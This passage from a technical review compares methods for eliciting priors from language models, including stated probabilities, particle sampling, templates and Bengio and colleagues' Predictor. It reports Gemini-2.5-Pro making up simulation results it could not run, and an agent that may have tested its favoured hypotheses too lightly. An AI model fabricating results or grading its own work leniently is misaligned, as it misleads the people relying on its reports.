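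The figures for separate chats probably exaggerate the effect of wording. The study counted any difference as a violation, however small, and sampled the answers with some randomness, so asking the same question twice might also have produced a violation. Some paired questions also weren't quite equivalent. For example, a court can "block" a rule temporarily without "striking it down".

Consistency within a single chat may understate how much the prior depends on wording. A model that has just answered 3% can stay consistent by repeating 3%, but if the other wording had come first, it might have said 10% twice. Both chats would be coherent, but the prior would depend on which wording came first. Asking about all the hypotheses in one chat, then repeating this with other wordings and a different order, would show how large that dependence is. In the India and Pakistan example, going from 3%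 to 10% multiplies the odds by 3.6, a change of 1.3 nats. That is far less than the 27 nats that Poelman and de Lhoneux's figures imply for two 20-token translations.

### Biased numbers and self-assigned priors

Coherent probabilities can still be wrong. *OptimismBench* (2026) tested 16 models from eight providers and found that 14 were biased toward optimism and two toward pessimism. An optimistic model might assign too much probability to the pump's cheap fault and too little to the expensive one. Reporting bias has the opposite effect when mechanics write up mainly serious failures. The two errors could partly cancel, but there is no guarantee that they will.

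The bias disappeared when the scenario included the base rate, because every model then repeated it. If the prompt includes the fact that fuses cause 60% of stoppages, the model will presumably answer 60%. This is a good prior if the maintenance records are good, but the information comes from the records rather than the model.

In *Toward Auditable AI Scientists*, Takahara and Mizoguchi (2026) recorded the priors an AI agent gave its own hypotheses. The agent, based on GPT-5.5, investigated which crystal structure a fixed computer model of atomic forces favors for each compound in a family, and why. It worked on three families and proposed 10 to 20 hypotheses for each. A registry stored every hypothesis with its probability, which the agent could change only by attaching evidence that passed a check. The agent could declare a hypothesis supported at a probability of 0.8 or higher and refuted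 at 0.2 or lower.

| Origin of the hypothesis | Mean prior |
|---|---|
| New | 0.35 |
| Inspired by an earlier one | 0.56 |
| Refinement of an earlier one | 0.70 |
| Merger of several earlier ones | 0.81 |

String probability would probably have ranked these in the opposite order, because a merged hypothesis usually takes more words to state. The agent's ranking makes some sense, since merged hypotheses build on ideas that have already passed tests. But a merged hypothesis that asserts everything its parents assert can't be more probable than the least probable parent. The averages don't show whether the agent followed this rule, because its belief in the parents had changed by the time it merged them.

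Every hypothesis with a prior above 0.7 finished as supported, and none ended below one half. Takahara and Mizoguchi suggest that the agent may have given high priors only to hypotheses that deserved them, or that it may have tested the ones it favoured too lightly. The second explanation is a serious possibility, because the average merged hypothesis started above the threshold for support and the agent itself interpreted the evidence. Across all the hypotheses, the priors of those later supported largely overlapped with the priors of those later refuted, so below 0.7 the prior was a weak guide to the verdict.

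### Agreement with exact Bayesian answers

A stated prior is more useful if the model can also update it correctly. *From Evidence to Belief* (Kim, Kim and Thorne, 2025) studied this with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. GPT-3.5's average stated confidence in its answers to science questions was 0.85 without evidence and rose to 0.94 with a correct supporting passage, as it should. It fell to 0.71 with a passage from a different question, although irrelevant evidence should not change it. An irrelevant paragraph before the question could shift a stated prior in the same way.

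Those models are now old, and Filbry and colleagues ran a stricter test on newer ones. They invented worlds of fictional proteins so that no model could know the answer from its training. Each world had eight kinds of protein and six possible experiments. The prompt gave the prior and the exact probability of every measurement for every kind, so the researchers could compute the correct posterior and compare it with the model's.

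Models that had to answer immediately did badly. In one small example with equal priors, the correct posteriors for two proteins were 0.967 and 0.033, but Gemma-4-31B gave 0.643 and 0.357. With its reasoning mode on, it produced the exact figures. In a harder version, the probabilities had no exact formula, and Gemini-2.5-Pro identified simulation as the method needed. When it couldn't run one, it made up the results and gave 0.847 to a protein whose true posterior was 0.261. When it could write and run code, all four of its probabilities were within 0.02 of the correct ones.

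These results remove one objection to stated probabilities, at least for models with reasoning and tools, but they concern updating rather than priors. The protein worlds came with a prior. In the study's other task, a game of 20 questions about animals, models without a reasoning mode used the true/false method to judge whether each animal fitted all the answers so far. Every animal fits when there are no answers yet, so a cat and an aardvark start out equally probable. Using "Does this fit the evidence?" as the fixed question measures something close to a likelihood, so measuring a prior requires "Is this true?" instead.

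### Sampling hypotheses without scoring them

A third approach uses the model only as a source of hypotheses. The Verbalized Particle Posterior of Zhang and colleagues keeps ten hypotheses in English, called particles. Each particle is a prediction rule, such as "the label is 1 if the digits add up to an even number", and a language model applies the rule to new cases.

To create the first ten, the method shows a language model a neutral instruction and a small batch of data and asks it for a hypothesis ten times, at ten different sampling temperatures. One of the two algorithms then revises each particle repeatedly:

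1. The model applies the current hypothesis h to a batch of examples.
2. It sees the errors and proposes a revised hypothesis h′.
3. The algorithm compares how well h and h′ predict the batch and accepts h′ with probability min(1, P(D|h′) / P(D|h)).

For classification, each right prediction multiplies the likelihood by 0.95 and each wrong one by 0.05. A revision that gets one more example right is always accepted, and one that gets one more wrong is accepted with probability 1/19.

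The standard procedure, known as Metropolis–Hastings, has a longer formula. It multiplies the likelihood ratio by

[P(h′) / P(h)] × [q(h|h′) / q(h′|h)],

where q(h′|h) is the probability of proposing h′ when the current hypothesis is h. Zhang and colleagues drop both ratios because they treat the model as a black box that returns text without probabilities. Their claim that the prior of a whole hypothesis is intractable is too strong for a single string if the model's token probabilities are available, since the chain rule gives the answer directly. It is a fair description of the total over all wordings of a hypothesis, which is the number that a prior needs.

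Dropping the ratios would be exactly right if every proposal were a fresh draw from the prior, because q(h′|h) would then equal P(h′) and the two ratios would cancel. The prior would affect the result only through which hypotheses are proposed. In the actual method, the model is given the data before it writes the first hypotheses and the errors before each revision. The same data therefore influence both which hypotheses are proposed and which are accepted, so the result only approximates a posterior. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the shortened formula breaks the mathematical guarantee.

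The other algorithm, a form of sequential Monte Carlo, gives the particles unequal weights based on how well they predict the 40 most recent examples. Early in the run, it divides the log-likelihoods by 10, so one extra correct prediction raises a particle's weight by a factor of only 1.3. By the end, the factor is 19. When a few particles hold most of the weight, the algorithm replaces the weak ones with copies of the strong ones and prompts the model to revise the copies. The better the hypothesis, the smaller the revision.

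Sampling removes the length penalty on individual strings and the competition between paraphrases. If six of ten particles are versions of "the fuse blew", their combined weight counts towards that hypothesis, and their predictions can be averaged without identifying them as paraphrases. Reporting bias and the risk of missing rare hypotheses remain. A hypothesis that makes up 5% of the model's proposals will be absent from about 60% of initial sets of ten, although a revision may introduce it later.

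The method predicted well on seven small artificial tasks. For the rule about even digit sums, sequential Monte Carlo was right on every test case in all three runs. A single hypothesis refined without a filter averaged 87.2%. An equal vote among five such hypotheses averaged only 67.2%, because the wrong ones outvoted the right ones. One of the two algorithms was best or tied for best on six of the seven tasks, at about 15 times the running time of refining a single hypothesis.

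We can learn little about the prior from these results because the evidence was so strong. A hypothesis that correctly predicts four more of the 40 examples than another gets 130,000 times the weight, which would overwhelm most priors. The pump manager has only one piece of evidence, a silent start button, so the initial proposals would largely determine the answer.

### Templates and formal languages

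Researchers can also restrict hypotheses to a template. For the pump, the template could be "the [part] [fault]", with eight parts and five faults, which gives 40 hypotheses. Each hypothesis has only one wording, so its probability isn't split among paraphrases, and all 40 are about the same length.

The template doesn't supply the probabilities. Scoring the words in its slots by string probability would still penalize "impeller" for being a rarer word than "fuse". Replacing the words with code numbers would avoid that but introduce the model's bias toward certain labels. A researcher could instead ask the model to state the 40 probabilities, or take them from inspection records.

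A fixed list makes the probability axioms easy to satisfy. If the 40 hypotheses exclude each other and cover every possibility, dividing each one's score by the total gives probabilities that sum to one. The probability of "an electrical part failed" is then the sum of the probabilities of the electrical faults, so it can't be lower than the probability of "the fuse blew". With free text, no correction satisfied the axioms without further assumptions.

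The template can't express some hypotheses. For example, "the fuse blew because the motor had seized" links two faults, and "somebody switched off the wrong pump" involves no faulty part. A hypothesis outside the list has a prior of zero, so no amount of evidence can make it probable. Adding "something else" as a 41st entry reserves some probability for the missing hypotheses, but without identifying them.

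Formal languages, such as equations or computer programs, allow many more hypotheses than a list. Zhang and colleagues mention several systems in which a language model proposes equations or code. They also describe BC-LLM, in which a language model chooses the concepts a classifier uses, but the classifier must be a linear formula. They object that such methods restrict the form of the hypothesis, and that equation discovery can't directly express verbal classification rules.

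Programs also have a wording problem, because many different programs do the same thing. For small problems, a computer can detect this by running the programs on every input. For example, two rules about the numbers from 1 to 100 are the same hypothesis if they accept the same numbers. But no general procedure can decide whether two arbitrary programs are equivalent.

Length remains a poor measure of plausibility in code. "Leap years" is shorter in English than the rule about remainders after division by three, but in Python the leap-year rule, "calendar.isleap(y)", is longer than the remainder rule, "y % 3 == 1". A prior that favours shorter hypotheses would therefore switch to the remainder rule.

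### Training a model to predict truth

The most ambitious proposal, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* by Bengio and colleagues, replaces text prediction with the Predictor, a model that outputs the probability that a statement is true. Each statement that describes a definite property of the world, such as "The fuse blew" but not "Hello!", names a variable that is either true or false. The Predictor takes a statement and a context and should return the Bayesian posterior given all the training data.

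Before training, a process called contextualization rewrites the data into two kinds of record. Direct measurements, computation results and proven statements appear as plain facts. Nearly everything else becomes a communication act of the form "source S asserted X", with the author, place and date. Such a record establishes that S made the claim but leaves open whether X is true. For example, a Flat Earth Society page from 2025 stating that the Earth is constantly accelerating upwards becomes a record that the Society made this claim in 2025.

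The truth of X then becomes a latent variable, which the system has to infer. Whenever a record shows that somebody asserted X, training must include "X is true" among the possible explanations for the assertion. The Predictor gives that statement a probability, and training adjusts the probability according to how well the statement helps explain the records. For example, a blown fuse could explain a mechanic's note, an invoice for a new fuse and a complaint about the stoppage.

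A separate model, the Explainer, proposes which latent statements to consider for a given question, and the Predictor assigns their probabilities. The system can then average the Predictor's answers over several sets of proposals. Generating a hypothesis often doesn't raise its probability, but a hypothesis that the Explainer never generates can't contribute to the average.

This design could in principle correct reporting bias. Suppose a workshop log contains 30 notes about blown fuses and 20 about seized motors, and mechanics write up one in five blown fuses but four in five seized motors. Dividing by these rates gives 150 blown fuses and 25 seized motors, so fuses blow six times as often as motors seize, although the log has only 1.5 times as many notes about them. Modeling the text doesn't require this correction, but a model that treats the notes as evidence about events could make it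 if it can learn the reporting rates.

The notes alone aren't enough to work out those rates, because 30 notes could equally come from 150 blown fuses with one in five written up or from 60 with one in two. The system also needs data that are recorded whether or not anyone finds the event worth writing about, such as readings from an electrical sensor. Bengio and colleagues include this requirement by assuming that the data become fully informative, in the limit, about the causal structure that observations could reveal.

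Using it as a prior depends on several other assumptions. At least one of the causal models under consideration must be correct. Facts about the world must be central to the models that best explain the data, since otherwise the system could account for the records just by learning who says what. The Predictor must also interpret statements as intended, and its training must come close to the ideal posterior. The paper argues informally for most of these assumptions and describes them as premises that researchers should test in any real system.

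The Predictor doesn't compute a statement's probability as a product over its tokens, so longer statements don't automatically get lower probabilities. But the architecture doesn't guarantee that "the fuse blew" and "the fuse ruptured" will get the same probability. Bengio and colleagues expect training to produce this consistency, because one shared meaning is a simpler explanation for paraphrases and translations than many separate ones. They suggest testing for it with paraphrases, translations, contradictions and entailments.

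The ideal posterior still needs a prior. The suggested prior favours short descriptions, as in the earlier Scientist AI proposal, so it depends on the chosen language in the same way. Here the descriptions specify causal models, which are in effect programs. Two programs that describe the same mechanism can both be true, so they needn't compete as two strings do. But the definition doesn't require them to be equally probable, and the system has to learn which programs are equivalent.

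No such system exists yet. Bengio and colleagues state what contextualization must achieve, but they give no completed algorithm for it and report no experiments. It can be hard to tell whether a sentence in a maintenance report is a measurement or an opinion, and an opinion recorded as a fact would directly mislead the Predictor. They don't plan to start from a pretrained language model, partly for safety reasons, although they say fine-tuning one on contextualized data could provide early evidence about the approach.

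### The methods compared

The table shows how these methods and some earlier ones do on the three tests of a prior. A fixed template comes closest to guaranteeing the first two tests, but only by excluding most hypotheses. No method has yet passed the third test on realistic explanations whose true frequencies are known from a source other than text.

| Method | Unaffected by rewording? | Obeys the axioms? | Tracks plausibility? |
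|---|---|---|---|
| String probability | No | Only as a distribution over strings | Partly, through what people mention |
| Domain-conditional PMI | Partly | No | No, because it cancels the prior |
| Sum over all wordings | Yes, if the sorting by meaning is right | Not for general claims and negations | Partly, with reporting bias |
| Scoring "true" or "false" | Length drops out, but framing matters | Not without a correction | Mixed evidence, and sometimes no correlation with correctness |
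| Stated probability | Partly | Mostly within one chat, often not across chats | Uncertain, with optimistic or pessimistic bias |
| Sampling only | Mostly, since paraphrases add up | Shares add up to 1, but general claims can rank too low | Partly, with reporting bias and missing rare hypotheses |
| Fixed template | Yes, with one wording per hypothesis | Yes, if the list is complete and its entries exclude each other | Depends on the source of the probabilities |
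| Scientist AI Predictor | Intended, but left to training | The ideal posterior does, and the Predictor approximates it | Intended, but untested |
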